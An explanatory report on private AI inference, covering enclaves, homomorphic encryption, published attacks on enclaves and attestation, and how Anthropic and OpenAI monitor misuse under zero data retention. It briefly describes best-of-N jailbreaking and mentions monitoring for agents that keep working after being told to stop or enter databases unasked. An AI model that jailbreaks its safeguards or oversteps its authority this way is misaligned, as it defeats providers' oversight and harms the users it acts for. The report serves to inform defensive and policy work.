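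Small models can also run in an enclave without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors. When the model fitted on one processor, the enclave usually reduced output by less than 10% and increased delay by less than 20%. When the model was spread over two processors, the enclave reduced performance by 12% to 24%, partly because the processors had to encrypt the traffic between them. For a 7-billion-parameter model with few simultaneous users, renting a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much as renting the processors to produce the same amount of text.

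It is still unclear how well this works for the largest models. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine with eight B200s, which have about 1,460 GB of usable memory in total. That is barely enough for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with little left for users' conversations. A bigger model would have to run across several machines, and they did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines.

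### Computing on data that stays encrypted

An enclave has to decrypt the lawyer's question before the model can use it, so the lawyer has to trust that the chip's maker built the enclave properly. *Homomorphic encryption* removes the need for that trust, because the server calculates with encrypted numbers and never has the key.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The lawyer's device picks a secret number, 101, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of 101. The value 3 becomes 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 5 becomes 5 + 4 × 101 = 409. The server receives only 710 and 409. It can add them to get 1,119 or multiply them to get 290,390. The device then divides each result by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 8 for the sum and 15 for the product, the same as 3 + 5 and 3 × 5. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and engineers can approximate the rest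 using those two operations.

This toy scheme would be easy to break. Real schemes add small random errors to hide the secret, and these errors limit how many multiplications the server can do in a row. Before reaching the limit, the server has to run a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*, which refreshes the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system built for an H100 in which each refresh takes over a third of a second and allows 13 more multiplications in a row.

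Kanpak and Unat used it to generate text with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards. The server had to choose each new token without learning which one it chose, so it processed the model's whole vocabulary every time. After many optimisations, reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each new token took 544 seconds, with 1,072 refreshes. At that speed, a 100-token answer, about 75 words, would take more than 16 hours.

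Reading a prompt is faster with the best current software. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running an encrypted 128-token prompt through Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. An unencrypted prompt of that length takes a fraction of a second. The system only reads the prompt and doesn't write an answer.

Progress has been quick. On an older test model, You and colleagues needed 24.6 seconds for a task that took 602 seconds in a system presented in 2025. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, a complete encrypted version of the same Llama model, and others can build on Themis. But the lawyer could run Llama 3 8B on an ordinary laptop, where it would use less than 5 GB of memory and answer within seconds. Homomorphic encryption will be useful to the lawyer only when it can handle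 models too large to run at home, which need far more computation.

It also leaves two problems that enclaves address. The server in Kanpak and Unat's design holds the weights unencrypted, so a thief who breaks in can copy them. Encryption alone also doesn't prove that the server ran the right model. A provider could substitute a cheaper one, and the lawyer's device would decrypt a worse answer with no sign of the substitution.

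### Sealing the weights along with the prompt

An enclave that hides the lawyer's question from the server's owner can hide the model's weights in the same way. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company that works with AI developers, describes a design that hides both. The design assumes that a developer rents servers from a cloud company, and that the developer, the cloud company and the user don't trust one another.

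The developer first encrypts the weights and stores them in the cloud, where the file is useless to anyone without the key. The enclave then gets the key in much the same way as it gets the user's question:

1. The enclave starts and creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. It sends a signed statement of its software, including its temporary public key, to the system that guards the key to the weights.
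3. That system checks that the software is a version the developer approved. It then encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its sealed memory.
5. The user's device checks the same enclave and sends it an encrypted question.

The cloud company's staff can't read the weights or the question, and the model's developer can't read the question.

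Much of the weights' security depends on where the developer keeps the decryption key. The easiest place is the cloud company's own key service, but a hacker who took over the developer's administrator account there could decrypt the weights by changing one setting. The safest option is to create the key inside an enclave and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's report on securing weights effectively requires this for its top two security levels, which are meant to stop attackers backed by governments. For the most dangerous models, they suggest sealing the weights during training so that nobody at the developer can copy them.

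Everyone involved also has to know what the program inside the enclave does. If only the developer and the cloud company can read the source code, each can check that the other isn't cheating, but the lawyer has to trust them. The developer could publish the code without giving away the model, because the program doesn't need to contain any secrets and receives the weights only after it starts. This would solve the problem if outsiders could also confirm that the running program matches the published code. The best way is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical program with the same fingerprint.

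A service can also protect the weights without protecting the user. In one version of the design, the provider decrypts each question before passing it to the enclave. A company could then read every prompt and still truthfully advertise that it uses confidential computing. The lawyer should therefore ask both whether the service uses an enclave and where it decrypts the question. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a service that is supposed to hide prompts and answers even from whoever operates the servers, according to its *Security Model*.

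*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between an enclave that the user controls, which holds the prompt, and the provider's ordinary GPUs, which hold the weights. Before the enclave sends numbers to the GPUs, it adds random values to disguise them. The GPUs multiply the disguised numbers by the weights, and the enclave subtracts the effect of the disguise from the result. In the team's tests, this reduced the share of tokens that an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34%, without changing the model's answers. The method doesn't need confidential GPUs, but it leaves the weights exposed on the provider's machines, so it adds no protection against weight theft.

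Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention another use that could blur the line between local and hosted AI, in which a developer installs a sealed model on a customer's own server. The law firm's questions would then never leave the building, and the firm couldn't copy the frontier model's weights. If the enclave had to request the key from the developer at every restart, the developer could withdraw the model by refusing. However, an enclave is hardest to defend against someone with physical access to the hardware, which the firm would have.

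Some people see enclaves as common ground between privacy and safety because they could protect prompts and weights together. A post on the forum LessWrong, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, argues that a thief would have to break the same protections to steal a model as to read its users' questions. Each side would then have a reason to pay for the other's security. The post gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will offer such a service by mid-2027.

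This would help prevent model theft, which is only one of the dangers that lead people to favour hosting. A criminal could use a sealed frontier model to plan a break-in, and the enclave would hide that conversation as well as it hides the lawyer's. Anthropic still requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models so that it can investigate misuse, which it couldn't do if an enclave discarded every prompt. The provider could run a misuse classifier inside the enclave, but users would then need to know what the classifier reports to people outside.

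## How can those proofs fail?

Before the lawyer's phone sends a question to a verifiable cloud service, it checks a signed statement about the server's software. The statement can't be trusted if someone has tampered with the hardware that produces it or stolen the key used to sign it. Even a genuine statement may describe software that has an unnoticed flaw or that a government has ordered the provider to install.

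### Tampering with the server

Someone who can open a server can break its enclave with cheap equipment. In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a small circuit board between the processor and its memory to read protected data on Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven said the board costs less than €50 and that the attack leaves no trace.

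A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a similar device, WireTap, from second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. It worked on SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted an Intel server's attestation key within 45 minutes.

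Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but the WireTap researchers soon extended their attack to current machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) again spent less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They took signing keys from fully updated Intel servers and extracted secrets from AMD's newest enclaves. They also used a statement from someone else's GPU to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running programs with no protection.

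These attacks exploit a trade-off in how server chips encrypt memory. To protect large amounts of memory without slowing down, the chips encrypt the same data in the same location identically each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but covered far less memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption method on existing server chips with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says a fix needs new hardware.

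The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice to customers, repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, for the same reason. But AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different attack that also required physical access.

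Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found more than a dozen organisations describing enclaves in confusing or false terms, which could easily have led customers to expect more protection than enclaves provide. Meta had said that an enclave keeps out people with physical access to the hardware. It told Goodin that WhatsApp's service has extra protections to stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD enclaves the service uses.

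The equipment has since become cheaper and easier to hide. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. The attacker needs physical access only once and does the rest in software. On Intel's TDX, the technology Apple uses in Google's data centres, the researchers could read a protected program's memory and make a program with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one.

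These attackers must all get physical access to the server and control its operating system, which is much harder in a large cloud company's data centre than in a rented room. But an ordinary attestation doesn't show the lawyer's phone where the server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't distinguish a reputable facility from an attacker's basement. Some services now accept only machines known to be in secure places, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they guard. This helps, but the user then has to trust the organisation again, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

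### Spying through the host's own software

Some attacks don't require physical access to the data centre. An enclave shares parts of the processor with other software on the host machine, and that software can learn something from which parts of memory the enclave uses and when. Security researchers call this kind of indirect leak a *side channel*.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used side channels to recover users' prompts from an enclave on Intel's TDX. Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The researchers watched the pattern of lookups from the host and worked out the words. Their reconstructions were on average 91.5% similar to the original prompts for Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. A confidential GPU doesn't help, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor.

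If the lawyer used such a service, a dishonest administrator at the cloud company might be able to read most of the termination clause. Hornetz and colleagues also built a defence, a tokenizer whose lookups form the same pattern whatever the text, and found the delay it added acceptable. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) also says that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack. Hornetz and colleagues say on their website that they warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. A user can't tell whether a service has adopted the defence unless someone has examined its code.

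AMD's enclaves, which WhatsApp uses, have had more serious failures. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that let a malicious host read and change everything in an enclave's memory and forge its attestation. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. XCA's *Mior*, published in September 2026, describes another software attack with similar results. *SKYFALL* describes a third attack, which recovers data from inside the processor.

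These findings matter more than the physical attacks for most users, because the enclave's main purpose is to keep out whoever controls the host. They are also easier to deal with if the chipmaker can issue an update. A phone can then refuse any server whose signed statement shows the old version, as long as nobody can forge the statement.

### Stolen and forged signatures

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated the safeguard that stops an AMD chip with outdated firmware from passing as an updated one. They attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with the current kind of enclave. Using only software, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its keys, which let them sign a valid statement for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. The firmware version a Milan chip reports is therefore no longer reliable,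 but a service can protect its users by refusing Milan chips.

An attacker who uses TEE.fail to steal a key from one chip can make a computer with no Intel processor pass as an Intel enclave. If the lawyer's phone accepts any genuine Intel chip, the attacker needs to break only one, anywhere in the world, and then get the phone to connect to the false server.

The chipmaker's root key is even more powerful, since it certifies all the others. Whoever holds it can create any number of false machines without opening a server. A thief might steal the key, an employee might misuse it, or a government might order the company to sign something with it. A transparency log wouldn't expose a false machine, because the machine would report the fingerprint of approved software while running something else.

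Intel and AMD sign their attestation statements with a method called ECDSA, which isn't one of the newer American post-quantum standards designed to resist future quantum computers. If someone could forge ECDSA signatures, they could fake a server without stealing a key or touching any hardware. Asking two chipmakers to vouch for the server would add little if both used the same method. Replacing the method might also be slow. Shen and Qin note that the first code an AMD chip runs, which checks the code after it, can't change once the chip leaves the factory.

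The blog Unmitigated Risk describes a cryptographic mistake in this part of the system. In February 2025, Google found that AMD was using an insecure hash to check updates to its processors' internal instructions. An attacker could have loaded malicious instructions on a machine with AMD's enclaves.

### Genuine statements about flawed software

Even if the chip is sound and nobody has stolen its keys, the phone can verify only which program is running, and that program may still leak information. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that attestation does not limit what timing or network traffic reveals. An attack like Whisper Leak could work on an enclave's answers too, unless the service disguises the size and timing of its packets.

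Someone therefore has to read the code, and auditors who do so keep finding problems. NCC Group and Trail of Bits both found some in WhatsApp's service.

Another flaw became public in July 2026, after both audits. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied the protocol that ties an attestation to an encrypted connection, and found that an attacker could let the user's device check a legitimate server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists WhatsApp's service among those affected and mentions no fix for it, though an internet standards group is adding mathematical checks to its work on the protocol.

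The chipmakers' own code also needs auditing. Google notes that its first review of Intel's TDX and a later one by Microsoft, both done with Intel, each found several vulnerabilities. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes Google's latest review, in which the team also used its Gemini model to look for bugs in parts of the code. Few people have the time or skill to read this kind of code, so AI could make publishing it much more useful, though attackers can also use AI to look for bugs in it.

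Researchers can't examine everything this way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The model is even harder to inspect because its developer usually keeps the weights secret. Even with the weights, nobody could tell by reading billions of numbers whether the model slants its answers.

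Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a way to check at least that a provider used the model it promised:

1. The provider divides the model's calculation into blocks and records the numbers that pass between them.
2. It sends the customer a fingerprint of these numbers, so it can't change them later.
3. The customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave repeats those parts of the calculation and compares the results.

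If a provider cheated in one block out of 100 and the customer checked 10, each audit would have a 10% chance of catching it. If the provider kept cheating this way, 20 independent audits would have about an 88% chance of catching it at least once. These audits take far less time than a full mathematical proof, which Jin and colleagues say can add up to 15 minutes for a single token. But the recorded numbers come from the user's prompt, so a service that promises to delete everything after answering couldn't keep them for a later audit. The method also assumes that the enclave doing the checking is secure.

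### What Apple's extra layers stop

Apple assumed that some of these attacks would work when it designed its service in Google's data centres. It says "we do not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attackers who control the machine outside the enclave, including those who use side channels.

The attack by Hornetz and colleagues requires special software on the host. In an ordinary deployment, the user's device checks only the enclave, so the host can run anything. Apple requires the host's firmware and operating system to be attested and published as well, so the server should fail the check if a cloud administrator installs spying software in either. This rule makes the known physical attacks harder too, since they also depend on controlling the host's operating system.

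Other layers limit the damage if an attacker exploits a flaw by sending a specially written request. A separate process does the initial processing of each request's network data, which should stop one request from interfering with another. Apple also restarts the shared inference software frequently, so an attacker who takes it over soon loses control. The service's private keys are in a different enclave that receives no outside input. An attacker who broke into the software running the model could read the questions passing through it, but couldn't easily copy the keys and use them elsewhere.

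Apple's second root of trust and its ledger of machines protect against forged statements. The hardest case is a listed server that someone at the data centre has physically altered. The ledger would still show the server as genuine, so Apple depends on Google's guards and on its own checks of the host's software.

Google's and NVIDIA's chips also have to work as promised. Apple's own server chips haven't faced the attacks described here. They may resist such attacks better, or fewer researchers may have had the chance to try.

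### Could a government order a change?

The 2025 order in the New York Times case made OpenAI keep chats that its servers already received in readable form. A similar order to a verifiable cloud service would not be enough, because the operator never has a readable copy to keep. A court would also have to order the company to write and install different software.

It isn't clear that an American court could do this. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. A judge in New York rejected a similar request the same month, and no higher court settled the question. Other countries give their governments broader powers. Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new users in Britain in February 2025, after press reports of a secret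 government order demanding access.

If a government forced Apple to approve software that kept prompts, the change couldn't stay entirely hidden, because the log would show a new fingerprint and the date it appeared. Once Apple published the software, researchers could compare it with the previous version and look for code that stored prompts or sent them elsewhere. Willison (2024), a software developer, was particularly impressed by this kind of transparency in Apple's design.

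But the log doesn't record why a version changed. Apple releases routine updates too, so the new entry would attract no special attention, and researchers might wait up to 90 days for the software itself. A government could also ask for a subtle flaw instead of an obvious recording feature, and the flaw could look like an ordinary programming mistake. Researchers might find it and never learn that someone had ordered it.

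A physical attack would not change any software entry in the log. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker might get access to a server through legal compulsion, corrupt insiders or tampering during delivery. A government could order a data centre's owner to install a device like theirs, though Goodin thinks it is unclear whether the law allows this. Apple's protection against targeting would still help, because investigators with a few altered servers would get a random share of everyone's questions and couldn't choose the lawyer's.

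Apple's requirement for two independent vendors also protects less against a government than against a thief. A thief would have to break into two vendors, but Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American, so the US government could send orders to both vendors involved.

### What does the user still have to trust?

For the lawyer, the value of a verifiable cloud service depends on who is trying to read the question. This table shows what the lawyer has to rely on in each case:

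| Adversary | Verifiable cloud service | Ordinary hosted service | Local device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious employee | No employee can combine access to a server with an unfixed flaw | The provider enforces its rules on who may open chats | Nobody at a provider has the chat; colleagues can't unlock the laptop |
| Criminal intruder | The chips, the published software and the data centre's security all hold up | The provider keeps intruders away from its stored chats | The lawyer installs updates and avoids malicious software |
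| State | No government secretly forces the companies involved to break the protection | The courts limit what the provider must keep and hand over | The law limits searches and hacking of the lawyer's own machine |

A verifiable cloud service improves on an ordinary one most clearly when the adversary is a curious employee. At an ordinary provider, an employee with the right permissions can open a user's chat. To read one in Apple's service, that employee would need a technical attack that few people could carry out, and would risk being caught just to see a stranger's supply contract. Apple's service therefore protects against this adversary almost as well as a local model does.

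Against a criminal, an enclave may be safer than the lawyer's laptop. An intruder who breaks into an ordinary provider might steal years of stored conversations, but one who breaks into an enclave gets only what passes through before someone notices. A laptop holds one person's history and usually has no security team. Hiding or deleting that history doesn't fully protect the user either. *I Know What You Said* (2025) found that a malicious program could reconstruct a local model's answers with 94.8% similarity by monitoring the processor's cache.

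A local model has its biggest advantage against a state, at least for people the state doesn't yet suspect. The state can't collect a million people's questions from one company if those questions are on a million separate laptops. A verifiable cloud service makes this kind of collection much harder than an ordinary host does, but a government with power over the provider, the chipmakers and the data centre might still manage it. If investigators already suspect the lawyer, they are more likely to seize or hack the laptop, where they can read the question whether a local or hosted model answered it.

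## How do providers look for misuse in data their staff cannot read?

Apple's service deletes each question after answering it, which protects the user but leaves no record to search for patterns of misuse. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a compromise for business customers. Conversations are stored for a while and software searches them, but the provider's staff can't read them. Both designs came out of a dispute over zero data retention (ZDR) that began in June.

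### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. To use either model, businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up and accept storage of their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule on every platform that sells these models, and to later models of similar ability. Older models stayed under their existing terms, so a law firm could keep ZDR in one workspace and open a second, with retention, for Fable 5. Consumer subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their chats.

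Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. One example it gives is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

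That example doesn't fully explain why Anthropic needs to store the text. The company keeps its classifiers' results even under ZDR, so it could notice many such attacks by counting an account's blocked requests, without storing the text. A count helps much less when every request looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described such a case to reporters. In her example, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

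Stolen accounts are another reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses. A thief using a law firm's API key might ask only ordinary programming questions, which would look odd beside the firm's usual work on contracts.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible organisations can also add their own encryption keys and get a record of who has looked at their data.

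### Why businesses objected

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. This is too strong as a general legal claim, because the GDPR lets a company store personal data if it has a lawful basis and suitable contracts. But those contracts take work, as Anthropic's customers told it. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend its agreements with them.

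Customers also objected to having Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations. Many accepted human review but wanted their own employees to do it. Anthropic gives privileged legal material and drug-safety reports as examples of information that only certain people may see. A law firm's staff already work under those rules, whereas an Anthropic reviewer would be one more person with access to the client's secrets.

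The rule also kept away at least one customer with no personal data to protect. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because the tests would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that businesses used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it could seriously hurt Anthropic's business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it too. Anthropic still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. About a week later, its main competitor announced that it would not adopt a similar rule.

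### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system that it said would let it keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how Private Safety Processing is meant to work:

1. A business sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safeguards check it by itself, as they already do under ZDR.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it provides the storage and the customer controls the encryption keys.
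3. Automated systems examine related requests together. They look for misuse, and for agents that exceed their authority, such as one that keeps working after someone has told it to stop.
4. If the systems find a problem, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether it needs to act against the customer.
6. The customer can investigate in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant material.

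The last step could be awkward for a lawyer. Suppose a firm defends someone accused of hacking, and over several weeks the lawyer asks the model to explain the client's programs. OpenAI might learn only that the firm's account had produced a serious alert about cyberattacks. The firm could see at once that the alert was a mistake, but OpenAI couldn't. If OpenAI didn't accept a general explanation, the firm would have to either show it privileged files or risk losing access to the model. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals among the difficulties with designs of this kind.

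Software can't analyse text that stays encrypted, except by methods far too slow for this purpose, so a provider's systems must decrypt text to check it for misuse, even with "customer-controlled keys". OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, which covers a separate product, describes one way of using such keys. The customer has a master key that OpenAI never sees. OpenAI encrypts the stored text with a second key, and the master key encrypts the second key. To read the text, OpenAI's systems send the encrypted second key to the customer's key service, which decrypts it and returns it. The systems then use it to decrypt the text.

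Private Safety Processing may work differently. In any such arrangement, though, OpenAI's software can read the text while the customer's key service is running. The customer can refuse further access by switching that service off. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the same point about both companies, that their systems can still access data kept from employees. The customer relies on those systems to show staff only the category and severity.

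### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The company said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the version that customers could try by late November. It works much like OpenAI's system:

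1. Each prompt and answer goes into the customer's own cloud storage. The customer sets the encryption keys and decides which of its employees have access. Once the transfer is complete, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner keeps a copy.
2. Automated systems analyse recent traffic as a whole. Anthropic says they look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also catch an agent that breaks into a database its user never asked it to enter.
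3. When the systems find a possible threat, they create a *Safety Case*, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect it from the firm's storage or feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts.
4. The customer's staff look up the conversations and decide what to do. No one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them, and neither company uses them for training.

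Who runs the automated systems depends on where the customer buys Claude. If a firm buys it through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that cloud provider's environment. For firms that buy directly from Anthropic, Wells Fargo describes the arrangement in the September announcement, saying that the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

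Anthropic doesn't say exactly where its software reads the text. EFS itself is free, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storage, for each read or write, and for *egress*, which means moving data out of the cloud account. The egress charge suggests that in some setups the monitoring software copies conversations out of the customer's storage to analyse them, although the record is still kept there.

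How far back that record goes is also unclear. Anthropic refers to a "rolling window" of traffic. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* interprets this as the same 30 days as before, while The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be right if Anthropic sets a minimum and lets customers keep the data longer.

More importantly, Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether the company itself learns about flags. Anthropic says they go directly to the customer, whereas OpenAI says it receives the category and severity of each alert. The announcement also doesn't explain how Anthropic would decide to suspend a customer who ignored a flag, or describe an appeal. If Anthropic receives nothing, customers have little to appeal against, but Anthropic also can't act on what its monitoring finds.

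In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options that the customer has to turn on. A law firm that chose only customer-owned storage might have its data in its own account without ruling out review by Anthropic's staff. The firm should check all three settings before telling clients that nobody outside it can read their documents.

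### OpenAI's three modes

OpenAI's developer documentation now describes three arrangements besides plain ZDR. They differ in how much data the company stores and whether its staff may read it.

The first, *ZDR with Private Safety Processing*, is the system OpenAI previewed in August. The customer has to set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements, described in a separate OpenAI guide.

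In the second, *Private Retention with Private Safety Processing* (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. No person reviews the content unless the law requires it. For at least one of its interfaces, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests, so some ordinary questions will end up in the logs.

Private Retention looks like the August option in which OpenAI provides the storage and the customer controls the keys. However, the documentation describes the logs as encrypted without stating who holds the keys, and refers readers to an appendix of a technical white paper for details. Who holds the keys matters most for the legal exception, because if only the customer could unlock the logs, OpenAI would need the customer's help to review them even under a court order.

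In the third mode, *Safety Retention*, OpenAI may keep content and have people read it if its classifiers detect that the content may break OpenAI's rules or the customer's contract. It treats the customer's other content as before.

A customer with ZDR may not get to choose among these modes. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a model from particular customers with written notice, and may then move them to Private Retention or Safety Retention. It can use Safety Retention only to investigate or prevent a severe risk, but it sets no such condition for Private Retention. A law firm could therefore do nothing wrong and still have to let OpenAI store its prompts in order to use OpenAI's next model. The notice would give the firm time to stop using the model, but OpenAI doesn't say how much time.

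Hospitals face the same possibility, because one that has signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can keep sending patient information to the eligible services in either retention mode. Suppose Ruth Kellner's hospital uses OpenAI's models to answer patients' messages, and she asks what dose of lithium would be dangerous. If her message is flagged, only software should examine the flag under Private Retention, but under Safety Retention someone at OpenAI might read about her diagnosis and pregnancy.

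Both retention modes also cover fewer services than ZDR. They work with the main text interfaces, but not with image generation, speech transcription or live voice conversations, all of which ZDR covers.

### Who sees what

The table compares these arrangements for a law firm that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. It leaves out the exceptions for illegal images and legal demands.

| Arrangement | Where the text sits, and who holds the keys | Whose staff can read it | Who gets the full alert | What the provider's staff learn |
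|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ZDR, either company | Nowhere, once the model has answered | Nobody at the provider | Nobody; there is no search across requests | The results of checks on single requests |
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic's servers; eligible firms can add their own keys | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, mainly after a flag | Anthropic | The flagged conversation |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options on | The firm's cloud storage; the firm holds the keys | The firm's staff | The firm | Not stated |
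| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The firm's own encrypted storage | The firm's staff | The firm | The alert's category and severity |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's servers; the August preview gave the customer control of the keys, but current documentation doesn't specify | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | The firm, according to the preview | The alert's category and severity, according to the preview |
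| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, for flagged text only; keys not specified | OpenAI's reviewers, for flagged text | Not stated | The flagged text |

In every row, the provider's software reads the prompt at least once to answer it. Software can also read some of the text again later, except under plain ZDR. All six arrangements will be unacceptable to a client who objects to any outside company's computers examining the contract, but one who mainly fears that a stranger will read it should be fairly comfortable with EFS or ZDR with Private Safety Processing, as long as the systems work as the companies describe.

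### The customer becomes the investigator

When Anthropic held the conversations, its reviewers could sort real attacks from false alarms. Under EFS, the customer has to do this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says security teams at regulated firms are now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar observation about OpenAI's design, reported in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He said this in August, before Anthropic announced a system much closer to OpenAI's. Gogia thinks OpenAI's approach is feasible because security teams have long worked from such indirect signals, but he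 expects verifying an alert to be harder.

A large bank may welcome the extra work. It already watches its employees for signs of fraud or theft, and Anthropic reports that such customers wanted help doing the same for AI agents. The bank also knows things Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the person asking about network intrusions works on its security team, so its reviewers could be faster and more accurate than outside ones.

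A two-person law firm is in a much weaker position. It probably has no security team, so if an alert came without prompts or answers, one of the lawyers would have to search through weeks of stored conversations. The firm may not be able to use these systems anyway, because both companies restrict them to "eligible" customers and neither has announced whether a small firm would qualify. Steve Leben's worry that only large organisations will get the strongest contractual terms seems to apply here.

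The arrangement works better against some kinds of misuse than others. If a thief has stolen the firm's API key, or one of its agents has gone out of control, the firm has good reason to investigate quickly. But if the firm's owners are planning an attack, a full alert warns them that they have been detected. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives. Whether that would be enough depends on how reliable the signal is, and neither company published error rates with its announcement.

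### How widely available are they?

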